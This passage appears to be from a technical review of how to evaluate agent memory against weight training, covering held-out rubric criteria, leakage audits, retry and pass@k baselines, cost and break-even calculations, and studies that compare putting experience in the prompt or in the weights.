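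$$\Delta_{\text{shown}} = Q_{\text{shown}}^{\text{with}} - Q_{\text{shown}}^{\text{without}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{hidden}} = Q_{\text{hidden}}^{\text{with}} - Q_{\text{hidden}}^{\text{without}},$$

where $Q$ is the share of criteria that the answers meet. If only $\Delta_{\text{shown}}$ is positive, the agent followed the list without improving in other ways. If $\Delta_{\text{hidden}}$ is also positive, the guidance had a wider benefit. Swapping the halves and repeating the test lets every criterion serve as a hidden one. Criteria that ask for nearly the same thing must stay in the same half, or the shown criteria will give away the hidden ones.

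The peer-review experiment could have used five of its ten criteria to guide the revision and the other five to grade reviews of new papers. Experts could also compare the reviews without knowing which skill produced them.

Trained models need a similar check, as the Qwen3-4B results from Ding and colleagues show. They tested each model on HealthBench and on RaR-Medicine, a medical benchmark whose questions and rubrics were not used in training. The table gives the percentage of available points each model earned.

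| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with HealthBench's rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then EvoRubrics without HealthBench's rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 |

Reinforcement learning with HealthBench's own rubrics raised the model's score by 4.0 points on new HealthBench questions but lowered it by 3.5 points on RaR-Medicine. An evaluator who used only HealthBench would have called this training a success. The full EvoRubrics method beat the untrained model by 14.2 points on HealthBench but only 4.5 on RaR-Medicine. The benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their rubrics, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of familiar criteria. Regrading the same answers with new criteria would isolate that effect.

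The version of EvoRubrics trained without HealthBench's rubrics also did much worse on RaR-Medicine than the untrained model. Keeping the official rubrics out of training therefore does not guarantee that the improvement will carry over to another rubric.

Using the same judge for training rewards and evaluation can also inflate the measured gain. In another experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash scored a model's answers both during reinforcement learning and on 81 validation prompts, where the average score rose by 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, the rise was 0.023, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Selection also helped raise the larger figure, because the researchers used those 81 prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints.

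### Frozen memory and memory that grows during the test

Testing an agent with a frozen memory shows whether lessons from earlier tasks help with new ones. If the memory grows during the test and the agent finds out whether each answer was right, the test instead measures how quickly the agent improves on the job.

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, built a benchmark for growing memories. It turns ordinary test sets into streams of tasks. The agent answers task $x_t$ using its current memory $M_t$, receives feedback $f_t$ on whether its answer $\hat y_t$ was correct, and updates the memory:

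$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\, x_t,\, \hat y_t,\, f_t).$$

Here $U$ is the update rule, which might append the whole record or summarise it. The outcome of a task enters the memory only after the agent has answered, so it can help with every later task but not with that one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51% of ALFWorld's 134 tasks with ReAct, which uses no memory. It solved 74% with ExpRAG, a simple retrieval method (different from the NAVER Labs system of the same name), and 92% with ReMem, which also lets the agent discard unhelpful memories as it works.

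The main results apparently come from memory banks that kept only successes, which the harness needed the true outcomes to select. Wei and colleagues also tested banks that kept failures. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, successes only | ALFWorld, with failures | ScienceWorld, successes only | ScienceWorld, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ExpRAG | 59 | 25 | 53 | 51 |
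| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReMem | 66 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ExpRAG | 74 | 76 | 46 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem | 92 | 92 | 62 | 69 |

When the memory bank included failures, Gemini's ExpRAG score on ALFWorld fell to about the level of ReAct, which solved 24% of tasks. Without filtering by true outcomes, that agent therefore lost roughly all its gain from memory. ReMem was less sensitive, perhaps because it can discard bad examples. But the prompt still labels each stored attempt as a success or a failure, so even these tests do not measure how the agents would perform without true outcomes.

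Streams can also contain near copies of the same task. ReMem's gains were larger on benchmarks with more similar tasks, with correlations of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. This benefit is real if the agent's work is just as repetitive, as an office agent's may be. A benchmark whose tasks are more repetitive than the real work will overstate the benefit.

An agent whose memory grows during the test has an unfair advantage over a trained agent whose weights stay fixed. By the last ALFWorld task, the memory agent may have learned from 133 outcomes that the trained agent never received. The table shows how to give both agents the same kind of feedback.

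| Question | Agent with memory | Trained rival |
|---|---|---|
| Do past lessons help with new tasks? | Builds its bank from training tasks and outcomes, then freezes it | Trains on the same tasks and outcomes, then freezes its weights |
| How fast does the agent improve when it learns the true outcomes? | Adds each outcome to its bank after answering | Updates its weights with each outcome after answering |
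| How fast does it improve without true outcomes? | Stores its own judgement of each attempt | Trains on the attempts it judges successful |

One outcome is often too little data for a useful weight update. If the agent being trained updates its weights after every ten tasks, the memory agent should also receive its outcomes in batches of ten, and both should get the tasks in the same order. For the last question, both agents can judge their own attempts the way ReasoningBank does.

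Developers may only want to know whether to add a growing memory to an agent they have already trained. In that case, the evaluator should attach the memory to both the original and the trained weights and let each agent build its own bank. The two banks will differ because the better agent will collect more successes. The interaction between training and memory will then include the effect of having a better bank as well as the effect of using it better.

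### Searching without a correctness signal

True outcomes can also help an agent between attempts at one task. If the harness checks each attempt against the true outcome and stops at the first success, a bad reflection can waste a retry but cannot spoil a correct answer. In real use, there may be nobody to confirm that an answer is correct.

Li and Tao (2026) removed this signal in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, using the true answers only for the final score. Their agents answer questions from databases and a knowledge graph, or carry out tasks with shell commands. The memory carries reflections between attempts at the same task. In best-of-five search, the agent makes five complete attempts in a row. In Monte Carlo tree search, it branches from promising intermediate steps, and a second language model scores each step without access to the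 right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best-of-five, no reflection | Best-of-five, reflection | Tree search, no reflection | Tree search, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 51 | 49.0 | 58.8 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| WikiTQ | 49 | 40.8 | 49.0 | 38.8 | 44.9 |
| KGQA | 69 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 23.2 | 34.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | 23.6 | 25.8 | – | – |

Reflection produced a statistically significant gain only with tree search, on WikiSQL (p = 0.031) and KGQA (p = 0.039). Li and Tao suggest that the step-scoring model discards branches based on bad reflections, whereas best-of-five completes every attempt, including those based on bad reflections. The KGQA results fit this explanation, since reflection fixed ten questions and spoiled two with tree search, but fixed five and spoiled four with best-of-five.

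The WikiSQL results are much weaker evidence that the search procedure matters. Reflection added 11.8 points with tree search and 9.8 with best-of-five, a difference of one question. Only one of the gains was statistically significant, but that does not show that they differ from each other. The best-of-five score is also a pass@5 score, which normally counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts is right. A user without the answers could not pick out the right attempt as reliably.

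Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reflections on every benchmark, but the agent on WikiSQL was the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, so some of the gain there may come from the stronger model's knowledge. On KGQA, Sonnet 4.6 was also the agent. But a different kind of memory, which only showed the agent what it had already tried from the same point, also reached 34.8% on KGQA. It fixed nine of the ten questions that reflection fixed, so the agent may have needed only a reason to try something different.

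### Auditing the memory

In *Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation*, for example, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) keep evaluation tasks, trajectories and outcomes out of the memory bank. They fill it only with successful attempts at training tasks and freeze it before evaluation. During training, a small network compresses retrieved trajectories into vectors, and context distillation trains the agent to work without them. On a test of tool use, the untrained Qwen3-4B had an average reward of 0.486 on its own and 0.631 with the vectors in its prompt. The trained agent averaged 0.637 without the vectors or the bank.

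Separate training and test tasks can still be near copies of each other. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the current task and the retrieved trajectory both involve adding a benefits plan, updating another, changing some employees' choices and withdrawing an employee, and only the names and details differ. The memory may be meant for reusing such procedures, so the evaluator has to decide before the test how similar the tasks can be without undermining the claim.

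Test results can also reach an agent through its settings. Zhang and colleagues apparently tuned their method on the test tasks. They compared several vector counts and training margins by reward on the tool-use benchmark, and the reward at the chosen settings was 0.637, the same as they report for the test set.

An audit can catch most of these problems if the evaluator plans it before building the bank:

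1. Split the data by room, repository or source document, so that tasks with shared answers stay on the same side.
2. Build the bank, rubrics and worked examples from the training split only. For each item, record the source task, the model or person that wrote it, and whether the writer saw the true outcome.
3. Search for near duplicates. Look for shared identifiers, answers and long phrases, then use the retriever to find the closest stored item to each test task. Read the closest pairs, because changed names can hide a copy.
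4. Choose the prompts, retrieval settings and checkpoint on validation tasks.
5. Fix the bank and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Do the same for the rubrics, examples and retrieval settings, and block writing to all of them.
6. During the test, log the text, source, rank and similarity score of every retrieved item, along with the task and step at which the agent received it.
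7. Afterwards, check the hashes and search the log for test answers and grading criteria. Report the scores with and without the affected tasks, using the same tasks for every agent.

A growing memory needs a new hash after each update instead of one for the whole test. Timestamps in the log should confirm that no task's outcome entered the memory before the agent submitted its answer.

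## Matching attempts, tokens and training cost

An agent that fails a task, reflects and tries again has had two attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the second attempt might have succeeded without the reflection. To find out what the reflection added, an evaluator must compare this agent with one that tries again without reflecting. The comparison should also match tokens and training runs, because many methods can raise a score just by using more of them.

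### Reflexion and plain retry

Reflexion's best-known result comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 80.1% of them when it wrote one program per problem, and 91.0% with Reflexion. With Reflexion, GPT-4 also wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem, ran its program against them, and reflected and rewrote the program if a test failed. Shinn and colleagues do not state a limit on rewrites.

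The agent never saw the hidden tests that decided its score, so leaked outcomes cannot explain the gain. But only the Reflexion agent had its own tests and extra attempts. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same procedure lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. There, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent more often stopped at a wrong answer.

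A closer comparison used 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 60% with its own tests but no written reflection, and 68% with both. This favors reflection, but the difference is only four problems.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reran Reflexion on HumanEval and added two retry baselines for comparison. The first, plain retry, calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests supplied with the problem. The second also raises the temperature with each try, which makes the later programs more varied. Over five runs, plain retry solved an average of 92.0% of problems for $2.51, retry with rising temperature solved 93.2% for $2.45, and Reflexion solved 87.8% for $3.90.

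Kapoor and colleagues describe all these agents as using the supplied tests, whereas Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own. If the reflection agent still used self-written tests in the new run, the retry baselines had better feedback. Even so, HumanEval results are no longer good evidence that reflecting beats retrying. Kapoor and colleagues do not settle whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks. Du's 2026 survey still lists the original comparison, 91% against 80%, without a retry baseline.

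Retry results also vary between experiments. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues found that agents without reflection never solved a question they had failed the first time. But in the *VRL-Bench* rerun with GPT-4o-mini, retrying without reflections solved 14 of 64 failed questions and finished one point above the agent with reflections. Evaluators therefore need to run the retry baseline in their own harness, with their own model.

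### Starting from the same first attempt

The main experiment in *VRL-Bench* is an example of how researchers now make this comparison. All methods share one recorded first attempt at each task. If that attempt fails, each method updates its memory in its own way and gets up to five more attempts, with the same limit on actions. The memory holds only failures from the current task or, in MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks, from the same type of task.

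The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, which also keeps written advice, normally learn across tasks, so the researchers adapted them.

| Tasks and model | Retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
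| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 46 | 59 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 39 | 45 |

Each memory method beat retry in some settings and lost to it in others. Reflexion's 16-point lead over retry on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano is probably real (95% interval 8 to 25 points), but with GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion scored below retry on both sets.

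A reflection can hurt by committing the agent to a wrong explanation of its failure. In one WebShop task, the agent with reflections failed all six attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Reflection and plain retry also solve different tasks. In a separate ALFWorld test, the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retry missed, but failed 13 that plain retry solved.

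This design matches attempts and actions but not tokens, so the tokens that the memory methods use to write and read reflections are not included in the matched budget.

### Choosing a baseline

Four baselines cover most cases. An oracle here is a checker that knows the true outcome.

| Baseline | What it controls for | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | The model and harness | It gives no allowance for extra tries |
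| $k$ attempts, and the agent chooses an answer | Extra tries when nobody can check the answer | A poor method of choosing hides good attempts |
| $k$ attempts, and an oracle chooses (pass@k) | Extra tries when tests or the environment confirm success | Users without such a check will get worse results |
| One attempt with longer reasoning | Extra tokens | Some models do not benefit from more reasoning |

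The evaluator has to run the $k$ attempts, because the average score does not determine pass@k. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on every task, and its attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.3$ on every task, five attempts would solve 83% of tasks. But an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest also averages 30%, and five attempts would solve only 49%.

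*MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@k to test a memory for a frozen model. The system rates each stored experience by the results that followed its use, and retrieves them by rating and similarity. It works through the same tasks ten times, and its cumulative score counts a task as solved if any of the ten passes succeeded. A fair comparison therefore gives the baseline ten attempts too. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

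| Condition | Tasks solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|
| One attempt without memory | 63.1 |
| Ten attempts without memory (pass@10) | 74.3 |
| Ten passes, with feedback from the same task only | 76.1 |
| Ten passes, with memories from all tasks | 79.8 |

The full system scored 16.7 points higher than a single attempt, but ten attempts without memory (pass@10) scored 11.2 points higher. Three of the four other memory systems in the experiment scored below pass@10.

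The retry baseline may be too weak. The experiments generally used a temperature of zero, except on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. If the attempts without memory also used zero, they would have been very similar, and more varied attempts might have solved more tasks.

A longer reasoning budget can raise an agent's score as much as a memory can. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.274 out of 1 at high reasoning effort and 0.447 at maximum effort, for about ten times the cost. More effort did not help every model, so the evaluator should try several levels on validation tasks and run the no-memory agent at the best level within the budget.

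### A cost ledger

Matching attempts still leaves out most of the bill. An evaluator can record the following costs for each method.

| Cost | Memory | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Practice attempts, reflections, summaries and discarded versions | Practice attempts, weight updates and failed runs |
| On each task | Retrieved text, calls to the memory system, and any change in reasoning length | Any change in reasoning length |
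| Latency | Lookup, plus every call the agent must wait for | Any extra turns the agent has learned to take |
| At a model upgrade | Retesting the bank, and perhaps rebuilding it | Training again |

Building a memory can use many tokens. In *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026), three systems that revise their own memory methods used 69 to 202 million tokens each over 20 rounds, depending on the system and benchmark. Reflection calls also multiply. *Reflection Is Not Always Worth It* (2026) considers an agent that reflects on $M$ recommendation tools for $n$ users over $t$ rounds, which takes

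$$(M+1)nt + 2n$$

model calls in total. With four tools, 100 users and three rounds (invented numbers), that is 1,700 calls, of which 1,500 are for reflection.

*EvoMemBench* (2026) counts the input and output tokens that both the agent and its memory module use on each task. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, also include the tokens used to build the memory. Their method replays a past decision with and without a new note, and keeps the note only if it shifts the agent's choice in the intended direction. On WebShop, it used about 34% fewer tokens than ReasoningBank and 59% fewer than Reflexion, and scored higher than both.

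Clock time is a noisy measure of latency. Zhang and colleagues attribute the largest swings in their running times to network delays, while retrieving and rating memories took only milliseconds. Counting the calls that must run in sequence gives a steadier comparison.

A memory can take less time to build than a training run but require more tokens to use. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), building a memory for competition mathematics took 10.5 hours, while reinforcement learning took 19.5 hours. But every memory agent in the study used more tokens per task than the agent without memory. Training costs should also include runs that produced nothing usable. If each run costs $r$ and a fraction $q$ of runs succeed, a usable model costs $r/q$ on average.

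### When memory shortens the reasoning

Good notes can also save tokens by reducing how much the model reasons. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*. A frozen model answers training questions, sees the correct answers, and writes critiques that explain them. At test time, the harness retrieves the five most similar questions with their critiques. Across three reasoning models and seven datasets, the critiques cut thinking tokens by an average of 31.95%.

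That saving is relative to an agent that retrieved five examples with correct answers but no critiques. The study also reports the tokens used to answer the 250 training questions in each dataset before any memory existed, which can serve as a rough no-memory baseline. The table shows average output tokens per question.

| Model and task | No memory (training questions) | Examples with answers | Examples with critiques |
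|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ranking items by several rules | 2,438 | 3,152 | 1,683 |
| GPT-5, medical statements | 468 | 445 | 502 |
| gpt-oss-20b, anime preferences | 222 | 2,765 | 905 |

On the ranking task, critiques appear to have made GPT-5's reasoning shorter than without memory. On anime preferences, they cut gpt-oss-20b's output by 67% compared with plain examples, but the output was still about four times as long as without memory. Accuracy rose from 52.8% without memory to 60.8% with critiques. These token counts exclude input tokens, which critiques increase.

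*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much token use can depend on which written skills an agent is given. On one server-monitoring task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 521,000 tokens with handwritten skills, 195,000 with an automatically improved version, and about 739,000 with a "self-evolved" version.

### The break-even point

Suppose training costs $F$, including failed runs, while a memory costs $B$ to build and adds $c$ to each task. If both agents solve equally many tasks, training becomes cheaper after

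$$N = \frac{F - B}{c}$$

tasks, or simply $F/c$ if the bank costs almost nothing to build. If the notes save more tokens than they add, $c$ is negative and a more expensive training run never catches up. If the agents succeed at different rates, the operator should compare the cost per solved task instead.

In an invented example, a training run costs \$2,500 and half of all runs fail, so $F$ is \$5,000. The memory bank costs \$1,000 to build and adds two cents per task. Training becomes cheaper after 200,000 tasks, or 200 days at 1,000 tasks a day.

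Suppose the operator switches to a new model on day 150. By then, the memory has cost \$4,000 and the training \$5,000. Training the new model brings the training total to \$10,000, while the old memory bank carries over for free. Training has now cost \$6,000 more than memory, and it will take another 300,000 tasks for the two totals to match. If a new model arrives every 150 days, they will never match, because each new model adds \$5,000 in training costs, while the extra memory tokens cost only \$3,000 over the same period.

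Kapoor and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for prompts. Searching for shorter worked examples on HotpotQA cost more at first but paid for itself after 1,350 tasks.

The upgrade calculation assumes that the old bank still helps the new model. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this. In their experiments, a bank built by Gemini 3 Pro raised GPT-5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 35.4% to 57.1%. But the bank came from practice on the same questions, so part of the gain may come from remembered answers.

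A stronger model may also need the bank less. In *MemoryTax* (2026), a test of question answering about a long conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 did best for its cost when it searched the raw record with a coding agent's tools. The test covered only one conversation, and its memories held facts instead of lessons from past attempts. After a model upgrade, the operator should therefore remeasure the memory gain and the cost per task before relying on the old break-even point.

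### What should be equal?

Researchers disagree about which resource a fair comparison should hold equal, partly because they want to answer different questions.

| Standard | What the evaluator matches | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | Tokens or processor time, including preparation | Which method makes better use of computation? |
| Equal information | Practice tasks, attempts and feedback | Which method learns more from the same experience? |
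| Equal deployment cost | Money and delay over the expected period of use | Which agent should an operator run? |

*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) compares four versions of a self-modifying coding agent at equal compute, 145.79 million tokens each. The version that chose when to put effort into revision led by 2.9% to 3.9%. A token limit prevents a method from winning by using more tokens, but it also lets a method that uses fewer tokens per attempt gather more experience.

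*VRL-Bench* comes closer to giving each method equal information. It excludes a tree-search method because searching shows the agent the outcomes of extra branches. The weakness of this standard is that one method may use ten times as many tokens as another to reason about the same failures.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that compute is a reasonable measure for scientific comparisons of models, but that buyers need costs in dollars. They recommend publishing input and output token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. The test must also resemble real use. On NovelQA, which asks all its questions about a novel at once, retrieving passages costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. Kapoor and colleagues found that retrieval costs less than a twentieth as much when users ask one question at a time.

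To separate training gains from memory gains, an evaluator should first match the information available in each condition. The evaluator should then report compute and deployment cost beside the four scores, so that an operator can see what each gain would require.

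## Giving the same experience to the weights and to the prompt

Published comparisons of training and prompting reach opposite conclusions, partly because they usually give the two methods different experience. If a trained agent beats an agent with notes, it may have had more attempts or better feedback to learn from. The result then doesn't show whether any particular lesson is better stored in the weights or in the prompt.

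*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that rewriting the prompt improved scores more, on average, than training the weights with GRPO. In the prompt method, a model reads past attempts and the feedback on them, rewrites the system's instructions, and keeps versions that score well. With Qwen3 8B on six benchmarks, this raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 out of 100, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. The prompt method used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. But it also used explanatory feedback, such as compiler errors and lists of unmet criteria, while GRPO received only a number for each attempt. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 38 to 32.

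Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Memento No More* that an agent did better with hints trained into its weights than with hints in its prompt. They wrote the hints for Llama 3.1 70B on ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by searching databases and documents. With every hint in its prompt, the agent answered 88.4% of questions correctly. After three rounds of context distillation, it answered 97.9% correctly with no hints in its prompt.

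Most of that 9.5-point lead came from hints that only the trained agent received. Between rounds, the researchers looked at its mistakes and wrote 32 corrective hints to train it on. After the first round, which used only the original hints, it scored 91.8%. The untrained model scored 96.9%, about five points higher, when somebody had selected the original hints for the current type of task and put only those in its prompt. Without that selection, it scored about three points lower than the trained agent did after the first round.

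Matching the practice tasks, attempts and feedback would remove these differences. To compare the two routes directly, an evaluator also has to give both the same items from those attempts, including any images. Two studies from October 2026 come close to doing this, one with a robot arm and one with agents that operate phones.

### A robot arm with one pool of experience

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) uses a simulated robot arm that has to bring its tip within 5 cm of a cube. In each round, Gemma 4 31B, a model that reads text and images, looks at the scene and names a target position, and a controller moves the arm towards it. After each attempt, the model writes a lesson. When a new attempt begins, the harness finds earlier attempts that started from similar scenes and adds each one's lesson and starting camera image to the prompt.

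Tu used this agent as the teacher and trained four LoRA adapters on the same 2,791 rounds from its attempts. All four learned the teacher's actions, but they differed in what they learned to write before each action: nothing, the teacher's reasoning, a short version of the retrieved lessons, or both. Tu then tested each adapter 100 times without memory and 100 times with the teacher's memory attached and frozen. The table shows the number of successes.

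| What the adapter learned to write | Without memory | With memory | Memory gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 22 | 48 | 26 |
| Actions only | 25 | 53 | 28 |
| Reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 | 34 |
| Lessons and actions | 19 | 55 | 36 |
| Lessons, reasoning and actions (the main adapter) | 26 | 53 | 27 |

The rows for no adapter and the main adapter give the four scores needed to separate the gains. Training alone added 4 points and memory alone added 26. The interaction is

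$$I = 53 - 26 - 48 + 22 = +1.$$

These figures are approximate because the score of 22 comes from a separate run of the teacher with its memory switched off, which didn't use the 100 starting positions shared by all the other tests. Even with matching positions, a simple 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −17 to +19. The memory gain is clear, but the test is too small to show whether training made the memory more or less useful.

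### Which comparisons Tu planned

Tu pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and tests in advance so that nobody could choose them to suit the results. The main hypothesis was that learning to write the lessons would score at least ten points higher than learning only actions. The scores were 26 and 25 respectively, with a 95% interval for the difference of −11 to +13.

This result can't rule out a useful benefit. Tu calculates that the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true ten-point gain, and calls this a flaw in the registered design. Tu therefore withdraws the claim that training moved the memory's benefit into the weights, but does not say the test disproved it.

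The actions-only adapter is also a demanding baseline because it learned from actions the teacher chose after reading its memory, and those actions may already reflect some of the lessons. The comparison measures what the lesson text added to the actions, which could be much less than the lessons contributed to the training data. To measure the full contribution, an evaluator could train another adapter on attempts the teacher made without memory.

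Another registered test compared the reasoning adapter with memory, which had 49 successes, to the main adapter without memory, which had 26. The 23-point difference is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0008), but the two conditions differ in both weights and prompt. Adding memory to the reasoning adapter without changing its weights raised its score from 15 to 49 (the interval for the gain is 21 to 45 points). Tu had not registered this comparison as a main test and labels it exploratory. The effect is large enough that this label hardly matters, although the reasoning adapter had the lowest starting score of the four.

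After seeing these results, Tu registered more runs, including one that gave the original model the memory. Tu expected this to do worse than the reasoning adapter with memory. It succeeded 48 times, compared with the adapter's 49. The interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13, so the adapter may still have helped or hurt, but the memory clearly worked without it.

Tu also found that the simulator reset the scene after 24 seconds, so some long attempts continued with a new target. Excluding successes that came after a reset, the main adapter scores 19 without memory and 50 with it, so the memory gain rises from 27 points to 31.

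### An average correction and a specific one

Tu suggests that training and memory conveyed different parts of the experience. The untrained model's first move was biased sideways, averaging −23.5 in grid units of about half a centimetre. The teacher's average was −15.8, and the four adapters averaged between −15.8 and −18.2. All four adapters, including the one trained only on actions, had therefore learned roughly the teacher's average correction.

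With memory attached, the reasoning adapter's average moved to −7.1 and its first moves varied more. The wider spread alone could be noise, but in the later runs with memory, the first move also correlated with the correction that the starting position required (0.29 to 0.49). Without memory, no adapter showed a positive correlation.

Tu thinks training made the arm aim a little further to one side on every attempt, while the retrieved lessons helped it adjust how far to aim on the current one. From this, Tu proposes a general rule of putting corrections that hold on average into the weights and keeping those that depend on the situation in the prompt.

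The measurements fit that reading, but they don't show that weights can hold only an average. A trained model sees the current camera image and can in principle learn a different correction for each scene. These adapters were small, left the vision part of the model unchanged, and learned to imitate only 992 useful rounds. Tu acknowledges that more data or a larger adapter might change the result. By the third round of an attempt, the main adapter's moves correlated with those of the agent with memory (0.40), but that may be because both were heading for the same cube.

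It is also unclear which part of the memory helped. The prompt contained lessons and images, while the training text contained only the lessons. The images alone might account for the memory gain, in which case the experiment compared images in the prompt with lessons in the weights. Tu did not test text and images separately. No condition had a placebo memory either, although the link between the first move and the required correction suggests that the content mattered.

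The benefit was smaller on a harder task that involved both arms. Memory raised the scored arm's success from 14 to 20 attempts out of 100, and the interval for the gain runs from −4.5 to +16.4 points. The memory bank for this task held 100 lessons instead of 547. Attempts that succeeded only with memory started an average of 13.9 cm from the target, compared with 21.6 cm for attempts that failed both with and without it. A hint about the first move probably helps less when the arm starts far from the target.

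### Splitting experience into four kinds

The robot arm's memory was one block of experience, but an agent can learn several things from a single trajectory. Wu and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier comparisons disagree. An agent using a weather app might learn both where the search field is and that it has to tap "Add" to save a city. If one of these is better learned in the weights and the other better kept as a note, the result of testing the whole trajectory will depend on how much of each it contains.

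Their method, component routing, splits an agent's own attempts into four kinds of item. For each kind, they turn the items into notes for the prompt in one version and train a LoRA adapter on them in the other, then test both versions on the same new tasks. The main experiments use three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MobileGym, a simulated phone with 20 apps, with three seeds per model and 1,106 test tasks per seed.

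| Kind of item | What it records | Recurrence | State-conditionality | Weights minus prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locator | Where a named button or field is on a screen | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Procedure | Three actions that occur in sequence in one type of task | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |
| State fact | A condition that must hold before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Lesson | An action that failed, with one that later worked in the same state | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |

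The last column gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points. Every kind of experience helped, both in the weights and in the prompt. Locators added 6.7 points in the weights and 1.8 in the prompt, while procedures added 1.0 in the weights and 5.2 in the prompt. The advantage of weights over the prompt is weakest for lessons, where the interval includes zero in three of six cases across the three models on MobileGym and on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of real Android apps.

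Recurrence measures how often an item turns up in unrelated tasks. For an item $d$,

$$r(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{t_i}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts that produced the item. For the $i$-th attempt, $t_i$ is the number of attempts at other tasks in the same app, and $m_i$ is how many of those contain an item with the same key. The key identifies the item, for example by the app and the name of a button. A back button that appears in every task would score one, and a button that only one task uses would score zero.

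State-conditionality measures how far an item depends on the situation in which the agent learned it. The researchers find pairs of occurrences of the same key and check whether their content agrees, for example whether the button is in the same place. Then

$$\kappa_0(d) = 1 - \frac{a_R(d)}{a_E(d)},$$

where $a_E$ is the rate of agreement when the two states are nearly identical and $a_R$ is the rate when they are only similar. If the content agrees 90% of the time in nearly identical states and 45% of the time in similar ones, the item scores 0.5. Many items never recur often enough to get a score. The figure for procedures on MobileGym comes from only 6% of them.

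### Can the two measures predict the better route?

Wu and colleagues fitted a rule that sends items to the weights if they recur often and depend little on the state. On both benchmarks, they fitted it on two models and tested it on the third, repeating this until each model had been the test model. The rule chose the better route in all 24 cases. But the better route for each kind of item was the same every time, so any rule that sorted the four kinds correctly would also have scored 24 out of 24.

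A better test split the lessons and state facts into common and rare items. Before running the tests, the researchers used the rule to predict which route would work better for each group. As predicted, common items did better in the weights, by 2.5 points for lessons and 2.9 for state facts. Rare items did better in the prompt, by 1.8 points for lessons and 2.1 for state facts. The pattern held for all three models.

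The next table gives average success rates on MobileGym, with other ways of using the experience for comparison.

| Condition | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No experience | 19.2 |
| Three attempts without notes or training | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuning on whole successful trajectories | 19.8 |
| One similar trajectory in the prompt | 18.1 |
| All four kinds in the prompt | 28.5 |
| All four kinds in the weights | 28.0 |
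| Locators and lessons in the weights, the rest in the prompt | 33.2 |
| Procedures and state facts in the weights, the rest in the prompt | 24.3 |

Assigning each kind of experience to its better route scored almost nine points higher than the opposite assignment. On AndroidWorld, the better assignment also beat putting everything in the prompt with two of the three models, and scored about the same with the third. An evaluator who tested only the whole collection would see a difference of half a point between the routes and might conclude that the route does not matter.

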